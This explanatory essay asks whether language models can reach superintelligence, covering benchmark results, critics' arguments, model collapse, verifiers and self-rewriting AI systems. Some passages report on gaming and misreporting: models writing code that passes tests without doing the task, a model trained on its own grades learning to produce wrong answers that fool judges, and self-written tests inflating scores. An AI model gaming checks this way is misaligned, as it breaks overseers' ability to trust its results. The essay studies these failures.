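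ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Chollet has changed his mind about the pace of progress. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models were drawing attention away from other research. In September 2026 he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A month later, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) still presented his 2024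 remark as a criticism of the industry.

In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If it had acquired a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, one might expect a smaller drop. But ARC Prize designs each version around what current models cannot do, so models will score low on each new version at first unless they have no such weaknesses left.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less in Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results fit with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that they don't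 rule out broader gains in reasoning. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what was in the training data, so both explanations remain possible.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The games in its test are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most problems outside a test. The old prediction that language models would keep scoring near zero on unfamiliar puzzles was wrong, but their skill on open-ended problems is still in doubt.

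### Reliable symbolic reasoning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at rules. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits and changed the final 1 to a 0. A person would see the rule "output equals input" and apply it to any number. Marcus concluded that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules that a system can apply to any value.

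*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported a result that seemed to support critics of language models. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed at larger ones, even when the prompt included the algorithm. Critics of the paper objected that the test partly measured how much a model can write. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767 moves, more than the models could fit into one answer. This length limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not those with eight or ten discs.

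An agent that can run code avoids the problem, because the program for any number of discs is only a few lines long. Astra went further when its harness included a code interpreter, writing its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it saw. Without an interpreter, it invented a compact notation for the rules and state of each game.

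Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its world. He has a point, since many of his opponents thought networks could do without explicit symbols. But the more important part of the dispute was whether developers had to build symbols in, and they did not if Astra learned to use them through training alone. OpenAI has not explained how Astra works in enough detail to settle this.

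Marcus now considers robustness the key question. He expects models to struggle with open-ended tasks and do best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks for AI. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had managed any of them. Many people can do the ordinary tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, so only the hardest are a suitable standard for superintelligence. These include writing a book of Pulitzer quality and making a Nobel-worthy discovery, which are beyond nearly everyone.

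### Learning from few examples

Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. Organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and contrasted them with teenagers, who learn to drive within hours.

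The comparison mixes two kinds of learning. Pretraining uses data extremely inefficiently, but a trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers emphasised this ability when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The action counts on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models can now learn a simple game from less experience than most people need. Those counts exclude any practice Astra had in training, just as the human figures exclude a lifetime of playing games.

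A developer can pretrain a model once and then run millions of copies, so inefficient learning doesn't necessarily keep a model from becoming very capable. It would be most limiting in fields with little data, such as rare diseases or a new area of physics with few experimental results. Public text may also run short within a few years, which would make a method that learned more from each page very valuable. Developers have found ways around much of this gap, but it persists.

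### Learning on the job

When developers release a model, they normally stop changing its weights. An employee who has spent six months in a job knows the customers, the unwritten rules and the mistakes to avoid, while a model starts each new conversation with the same weights it had at release. Patel argued in a 2025 essay that this inability to learn on the job is the main reason to expect AGI later than many people do. He compared working with such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next beginner, a method that would fail however good the instructions became.

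The obvious remedy is to update the weights as the model works, but this can erase what the model already knows. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits, then taught it to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. Training on the new examples had overwritten the weights that the old examples depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces it, but doing so separately for every user is expensive.

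Present systems mostly rely on notes, in which an agent writes down what it has learned for another copy to read later. This works well for facts and explicit rules, as Astra's notes show, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Developers also train new models often. ARC Prize lists OpenAI models from 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026, and each could have learned from the use of earlier ones. An AI company as a whole therefore keeps learning, in steps of a few months, and a lesson trained into the weights reaches every copy at once. But a single agent still can't get steadily better at a job the way a person does, and this may be the most important gap for long projects.

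### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a model in pretraining never acts, and events in the world can't contradict its predictions. Sutton also thinks it lacks a real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything outside the model.

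Richard Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. His view is awkward for people who defend scaling, since many of them cite his 2019 essay. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models use enormous computing power, but they also rely on human writing more than any earlier kind of AI. Sutton thinks they will be overtaken for the same reason that chess programs based on search overtook those based on the advice of masters.

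Sutton's criticism is right about pretraining, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model does learn from the results of its actions. An agent that runs its code and gets an error message learns what happened, not what someone would have said. Sutton wants something much broader, a system that keeps learning from an uncontrolled world throughout its life. Current training uses artificial environments with prepared tasks and usually ends before release. Developers have therefore adopted only part of his programme, and they needed pretraining to make it practical, because a system that began by trying random actions would almost never write a working program and would have almost nothing to learn from.

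### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta to found a company that works on an alternative.

LeCun thinks that text contains too little information about how the world behaves. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. This gives

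16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A large language model's training text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, yet a child has learned how objects fall, roll and break from roughly the same amount of data. LeCun's preferred design therefore learns from video. It predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, because most details, such as the exact movement of leaves, are unpredictable and unimportant. In 2025 Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot data, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data.

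Later models have weakened two of LeCun's earlier arguments. In 2022 he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models soon answered such questions correctly. He also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of being an irreparable mistake, an answer of *n* tokens is sound with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would have about one chance in 22,000 of being sound. The formula is correct, but mistakes are seldom irreparable, and reasoning models go back and fix many of theirs.

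AI systems are still better at stating facts about tables than at clearing them. Whether this gap in physical skill blocks superintelligence depends on the definition. Under the definition based on remote work, a system would not need to handle objects itself, but it would need to understand the physical world well enough to design a machine or plan an experiment. Simulations and measurements could supply part of that understanding. Developers already train their models on images and video as well as text, so "language model" is no longer an exact name for the systems LeCun criticises.

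### When does an addition become a new paradigm?

Critics and defenders often agree that a language model alone is not enough, but disagree about who was right once someone adds what was missing. Base models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the critics were right that more pretraining alone would not solve it. Adding reasoning did solve it, which one can describe as either the failure of a paradigm or an improvement to it.

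Astra's two scores led to the same argument. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the 99.9%. The harness did make a big difference, because even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in it, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. But it contains no knowledge of the games and mainly lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. The model also mattered, since Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8%. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in the summer, saying that GPT-5.6 beat Opus 5's 30.2% when it could retain its reasoning, as The Decoder reports. ARC Prize defended the common setup as the fair way to compare models.

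Other harnesses build in more of the problem-solving method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, which scored 100% on the public games in July, before Astra's release. Tycho has a language model write a program that simulates the game, test the program against observations and use it to plan. People supplied this method of forming and testing hypotheses, and the model carried it out. If an addition works on many kinds of task without such guidance, it is more reasonable to count the result as an ability of the model.

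LLMs already learn to reason and use tools after pretraining, so adding notes or search doesn't change the paradigm. Neither would a method for updating the weights during use. A system that learned mainly from video or from its own actions, and used a language model only to talk to people, would belong to a different paradigm. Cases in between will have no clear classification, but knowing how long an addition takes is more useful for forecasting. A company can change a harness in weeks. Replacing pretraining could take years and might make much of the company's earlier investment worthless.

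### Newport's case that superintelligence is a fairy tale

The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". He wrote the essay after Anthropic employees said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone.

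The day before, Newport (2026) had argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that they were really talking about agents, which he describes as ordinary programs that blindly carry out a language model's suggestions. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent "on their own", because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. He still considers agents with hacking tools and little supervision dangerous.

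His description is accurate but doesn't limit what agents can do, since that depends on how good the suggestions are. A reader objected in the comments that models had gone from below 2% on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it within the year, and another replied that benchmarks are self-contained checks of knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 is self-contained, but it is designed to require hardly any knowledge. The better defence of Newport is that several gaps remain in learning and open-ended work, and each could take a real innovation to close. But he doesn't specify which innovations are missing or why they would take long. The essay's title also calls superintelligence a fairy tale, while its text supports only the weaker claim that we don't know whether it is possible.

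### Could a system with these gaps do the research that closes them?

Newport anticipates the reply that models will find the missing innovations themselves. He calls it a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and a way to avoid technical details. Some of its supporters do leave out the details. According to akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that Claude will discover, entirely by itself, "compute multipliers", which are improvements that get the same result from less computation. Neither forecast explains how a model would find something as different as a replacement for pretraining.

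There is no logical reason a language model couldn't invent a method that gives a system an ability the model lacks. A researcher doesn't generally need to have an ability to find a way to give it to a system, though a few other conditions must be met. The engineers who built the first electronic computers, for example, could not calculate nearly as fast as their machines.

For language models to help develop an ability they lack, the research must not depend on that ability, or people must be able to fill in. A model that forgets everything between sessions could still test a hundred remedies for catastrophic forgetting, because each test is short and a file can hold the results. It would have more trouble with a two-year project whose lessons are hard to write down. Progress must also be measurable. Researchers can easily measure forgetting by training a network on one task, then on another,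 and testing it on the first. They can also easily measure learning from little data by fixing the amount of text and comparing the loss. Physical skill requires slower tests with robots. Nobody has a good automatic test for judgement about which questions are worth asking, so agents would find this weakness the hardest to repair, and it is the one that most limits them as researchers. Finally, the experiments must be affordable. A method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, and a company can't try thousands of ideas at full scale.

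If these conditions hold, "LLMs are a dead end" proves less than it seems to. Let *d* be the probability that the direct route succeeds, and *i* the probability that the indirect route succeeds if the direct one fails. The chance that language models lead to superintelligence by one route or the other is then

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *i*

A critic who gives the direct route a 10% chance, and the indirect route a 40% chance if the direct one fails, should put the total at 46%. Arguments about what language models can never become affect only *d*. To bring the total down, the critic also has to show that language models would be poor at research, or that the necessary ideas are out of reach for people and models working together. Whatever stops the direct route might also make the indirect one less likely to work. Poor judgement would reduce its chances much more than clumsiness with physical objects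 would.

The indirect route also bears on Chollet's old complaint that language models drew talent and money away from better ideas. That may have delayed progress, and the lost time won't be made up if the models turn out to be poor researchers. If they are good researchers, they can help develop the neglected ideas, including LeCun's and Sutton's.

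## Can a model improve by learning from its own output?

If AI systems are to build better successors, those successors will have to learn partly from AI output. Public human text may also run short within a few years. Whether a model gains or loses by learning from its own output depends mostly on what selects that output. Language models can deteriorate when they learn from their own output, which researchers call model collapse, much as a student who copies out old essays learns no new history and may add a few mistakes. AlphaGo Zero, however, learned only from its own games and became stronger than any human player.

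### How model collapse works

A very simple model could be a list of 100 different items. Its next generation is a new list, made by picking a random item from the full old list 100 times. Each pick has a 99% chance of missing an item that appears once in the old list, so that item vanishes in a single generation with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It can never return, because each new list contains only items from the one before.

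Diversity also declines steadily. Let D be the chance that two random picks from a list differ, where both picks may land on the same entry. In the new list, they land on the same entry one time in 100, and then they can't differ. Otherwise they are two independent copies from the old list, which differ with probability D. The expected diversity of the new list is therefore

D′ = (1 − 1/100) × D

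After 100 generations, expected diversity is about 37% of its starting value, and after 500 it is below 1%. Eventually the list holds 100 copies of a single item, determined by chance.

Now suppose that each pick has a 10% chance of coming from the original list instead of the latest one. An item that vanishes returns after about ten generations on average, and expected diversity levels off at about 95% of its starting value. In this example, a steady 10% share of real data is enough to stop the decline.

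The idea that language models collapse when trained on model-generated data comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Sampling error is the main cause, but a network that can't represent the data exactly or a training procedure that introduces distortions can add to it.

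Their experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor.

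Shumailov and colleagues also prove that collapse is inevitable in some simple cases, but the proof assumes that each generation sees only data from the one before. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if they keep it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write an equally large set of new ones, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The loss on unseen stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. Models trained on ever larger sets of generated stories, without the originals, still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written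 the original stories, so the fixed source that prevented collapse did not have to be human.

The mathematics of linear models helps to explain this. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the *n*th generation supplies only 1/*n* of the data and adds about 1/*n*² as much squared error. In the simplest case the total is at most

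1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. After 100 generations, the two methods differ by a factor of about 60.

Accumulating data does not always prevent degradation. In the same study, image generators still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that models can still degrade if they train on a fixed-size selection from the accumulated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. But the pretraining losses of leading models have kept falling as the web has filled with AI text since 2022, so collapse has not been a serious obstacle in practice.

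### Why imitating yourself teaches you nothing

Avoiding collapse is a much lower bar than improving. Suppose a model trains on exact random samples from its own distribution *p*. Averaged over all possible outputs *y*, the adjustment to its weights is proportional to

Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average adjustment is zero. A model that already matches its training data perfectly has nothing to learn from them.

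Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, came close to testing this. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers, for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But it became more confident, and the fifth of its answers it was most confident in went from 86.7% accurate to 80%. Most of the change came from training twice on each answer, and the rest from a common sampling method that leaves out unlikely tokens. In a single run without either, the variety of its answers stayed flat, as the calculation predicts.

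A model might do better by choosing among its answers. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in recursive training grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this if it filters its output by its own confidence. As Sumit and colleagues describe the method, the original base model scores several candidate answers to each prompt and never changes, so it acts as a fixed outside reference, like the original list in the example. When Sumit and colleagues instead had each round's model keep the half of its answers it was more confident in, overconfidence grew faster than with a random half, though they ran this test only once.

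### Zenil's argument against self-improvement

In January 2026, the computer scientist Hector Zenil used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. In his account, a self-training system must degenerate as the share of outside data in each training round shrinks towards zero. It would lose diversity because each round uses a finite sample, and its model of the world would drift at random because too little outside data would remain to correct it.

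Zenil has since retitled and revised the work, and the latest version corrects some claims that were too strong. In its simplest model, each round mixes a share α of the true distribution with the current one. If the shares in successive rounds are α₀, α₁, α₂ and so on, the fraction of the original error that remains is

(1 − α₀) × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × …

This can go to zero even if the outside share does too. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the outside share has fallen to 1% by round 99, but so has the remaining error. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half. The total outside influence matters, not whether the latest share is small. (The samples must also grow fast enough to keep random noise down.)

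The remaining theorem is true but narrow. A model trained in a closed loop only to reproduce its own distribution has no tendency to improve, and with finite samples it loses diversity. The theorem does not apply if something independent of the model determines which outputs to keep. Zenil now gives self-play, proof checking and measuring how fast programs run on a real computer as examples, and accepts that a system could write nearly all its own training data in these cases. The latest version of the paper also describes leading systems such as Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical language models, though still limited.

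Zenil's discussion also relies on the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If M is some fact about the world, D is everything a system has to go on, and Y is anything it computes from D, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Processing data can't add information about the world that the data lacked. Enlarging a blurred photograph can't recover a number plate if the blur has destroyed it, and a model can't work out the genome of a newly discovered virus by thinking about what it already knows. It needs a measurement.

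However, the inequality limits information, not ability. A printed phone book names the owner of every listed number, but finding the owner of a given number could take days of reading. Computation makes such information usable without adding any. Mathematics is the extreme case, since the axioms already determine what follows from them. In this sense the AI-written proofs of 2026 contained no new information, but mathematicians had failed for decades to find them. Zenil makes the same distinction in the paper's latest version, and acknowledges that the program-searching methods he favours obey the inequality too.

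A model can improve by learning from its own output even without a verifier. In 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had Google's PaLM model answer each question many times, then trained it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. Its score on grade-school math problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. If the right answer appears in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the most common answer will almost always be right. But if one mistake appears in half the attempts, training will reinforce it. The method also stops working once the model gives its most common answer every time.

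### The arithmetic of a verifier

A verifier can take a model further. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the model is right 20% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 18 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so 82% of the new training data is right, even though the model wrote all of it. If the checker instead accepts 50% of wrong answers, it keeps 40 of them, and only 31% of the selection is right. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the selection is no better than the model's unfiltered output.

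Harder problems need a stricter checker. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, less than 2% of the answers the first checker accepts would be right. To get back to 82%, a checker could accept only one of every 5,000 wrong answers. This is a serious difficulty for self-improvement, because a model has the most to learn from problems it seldom solves.

Repeated training makes matters worse if the checker always makes the same mistakes, because the model learns to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts. In the first example, training could stall with the checker accepting every answer but only 82% of them right.

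Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove that in linear regression an outside verifier brings early gains, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, including its errors. The gains therefore level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then on its own images for 40 rounds. The generator deteriorated badly without a verifier, but when one filtered the images, it ended up producing digits that looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

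### Proof checkers, program tests and games

Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to a perfect verifier, with *b* practically zero. Even a model that succeeds once in a million attempts could collect reliable training data by keeping only the proofs the checker accepts, if its developers could afford to run that many attempts. But a proof checker does not check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a model could still get credit for proving something easier.

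Program tests are less reliable because they cover only some inputs. A sorting program may pass three tests and still fail on an empty list. A model can also learn to write code that passes the tests without doing the job. If developers trained a model on code changes like those in METR's check of a popular benchmark, maintainers would not want about half of the examples marked as successes.

Weaker checks may not prevent collapse. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained four small programming models on code the models had written. After five rounds, every model was worse than at the start, whichever filter the researchers applied to the code. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B initially solved 37.2% of the problems in one benchmark. It ended at 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% when the training data included only code that compiled, and 12.2% when the model selected the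 code it scored highest.

The compilation check was independent of the model and accurate about what it measured. It raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%. But a program can run and still give the wrong answer, and none of the filters checked whether the code solved its task. An outside check is therefore not enough if it measures the wrong thing. The self-scoring filter did better than the compilation check on this benchmark but worse on another, and in the clearest case its scores rose while correctness fell. Song and colleagues prove that filtering by a model's own scores has no effect if the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write.

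The rules of a board game leave no such gap, and self-play also supplies an opponent that improves at the same rate as the player. Two equal players each win about half their games, so the results remain informative at every skill level. A model that trains on a fixed set of mathematics problems learns little from the ones it always or never solves, so developers have to keep finding new problems of the right difficulty.

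Even self-play can leave a program with serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mostly by playing itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by setting traps that KataGo failed to detect, and human experts could learn to do the same. The rules of Go gave the correct result for every training game, but those games had not prepared KataGo for this strategy.

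### Can models judge each other's answers?

Most work can't be checked like a proof or scored like a game, so developers often have a language model grade the answers. A model trained on those grades may become more persuasive instead of more accurate.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with judges that had no reference answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low, and measured that accuracy against official solutions. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were right, about the same as before. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter and looked well organised, but contained arithmetic errors.

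Using other judges did not solve the problem, because models from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. A panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of them. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the model learned to produce wrong answers that all three judges accepted. A panel helps if its members make unrelated mistakes, but these judges tended to accept the same plausible wrong answers.

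The remedy was to have the judge commit to an answer of its own. Telling it to recompute the solution hardly helped, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Solving the problem without seeing the model's answer worked equally well. Applying the formula above to Zhou's figures, for a model that is right 20% of the time, shows how much difference this makes to the training data:

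| How the judge decides | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the answer, before self-play | 96.4% | 65.1% | 27% |
| Rates the answer, after self-play | 96.5% | 90.6% | 21% |
| Solves the problem itself and compares | 97% | 1.2% | 95% |

After self-play, the ordinary judge was thus almost useless as a filter. But the share of answers it accepts can exceed the share that are right by at most the model's error rate, so the effect is smaller when the model is more accurate. When Zhou let the model reason and it got 84% of the problems right, the difference was under nine percentage points. The failure is also not inevitable, since it occurred in only three of five runs with Google's Gemma model.

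A more important limit of the remedy is that the judge has to solve each problem itself, so it can't certify a solution that is beyond its own ability. Superintelligence would require many such solutions. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so it already had the ability that the training was supposed to produce. Using it as the reward prevented the false progress but did not raise accuracy. On programming problems, the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them first made its judgements worse. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which excludes essays and research plans.

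Judges can sometimes get around this because some solutions, such as proofs, are usually easier to check than to find. A judge that runs code or looks up a source also gets evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. But such a judge is more like a program test, and it works only where there is something to run or look up.

### Where the outside signal comes from

AI companies have many sources of outside information besides human text. Experts write tasks and grading rules, computers run the programs that models write, and users accept or reject the results. Simulators can test a design for a chip or an aircraft wing, as long as they reproduce the relevant physics, and laboratories can test a new material. These sources can be useful without supplying much text, because one negative experimental result can rule out a hypothesis that a model would otherwise have repeated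 in thousands of training examples.

Part of AI research has good verifiers. For example, researchers can measure the loss of a small test model, or time a program that should run faster and check it against a set of tests. These checks take fairly few resources, so this kind of improvement doesn't depend on a model's opinion of its own work.

Feedback is much harder to get when outcomes are slow or expensive, as with medical trials and full-scale training runs. Some work has no agreed test. For example, when models designed AI evaluations for METR, experienced people had to judge them, and their time is much scarcer than computation. Developers can train a model to predict such judgments, but another model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

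Zenil argues that the hardest case is when the evaluator has to improve too. In Go the test never changes, but a system that was getting better at everything would need new and harder tests. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that if the system can write those tests itself, a rising score may mean only that the test has changed. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the system's reach, as Zhou did with the official solutions. They also have to replace those tests when they become too easy, which is difficult if no person can solve the new problems and no program can check the answers.

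## How far have AI systems that rewrite their own code got?

Self-improvement is easiest to try in software, because a computer can often run a changed program and measure the result within minutes. Much of an AI system is also ordinary software, including the training code and the harness, which gives a trained model its tools, memory and instructions. Since 2025, several teams have built systems that rewrite such code, and some of these systems rewrite their own.

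These systems all run much the same loop:

1. A language model reads the existing code, and often the scores of earlier attempts, and proposes a change.
2. The computer runs the changed code.
3. An evaluator scores the result.
4. The system keeps the change or discards it, depending on the score, and starts again.

An AI system that rewrites its own code can make hundreds of changes without a person approving each one. But before it starts, people set the goal, the scoring method, the budget and usually the underlying language model.

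### Better algorithms and training code

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known loop of this kind. The system keeps a population of programs. Gemini models modify some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the high scorers can be modified again later. One result, a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models had therefore slightly improved the process that produces their successors.

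The saving was small because the routine is a small part of training. Running 1.23 times as fast cut the routine's own time by about 19%. Since this reduced total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To do much better, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many other parts of training or find a better training method.

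AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical results. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

But AlphaEvolve doesn't choose its problems or change Gemini's weights, and the user typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. Developing the evaluator can take much longer than the search. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

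In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much smaller system called autoresearch. An agent edits a single file of about 630 lines, which contains a small language model and its training procedure. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and measures its loss per byte of text, which stays comparable even if the agent changes the tokenizer. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change. The agent is not allowed to change the code that prepares the data and measures the loss. A person writes its instructions.

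The blog VibeCodeHQ reports that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes in one of Karpathy's runs and 29 of 276 in another. Verdent, a software company, reports that a two-day run of about 700 experiments found about 20 improvements. Karpathy reported that these also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. This is progress on training code, but the small model being trained never replaces the agent, so the agent gets no better at making changes.

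### Agents that rewrite agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewriting itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change on programming tasks.

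The experiment started with a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version entered the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one.

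The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Its improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and picking the best. It could not change the weights of its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive. The improvements carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

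On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks probably came from picking an agent that happened to do well on them.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research tasks. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite if the new research agent gets better results on data it has never seen.

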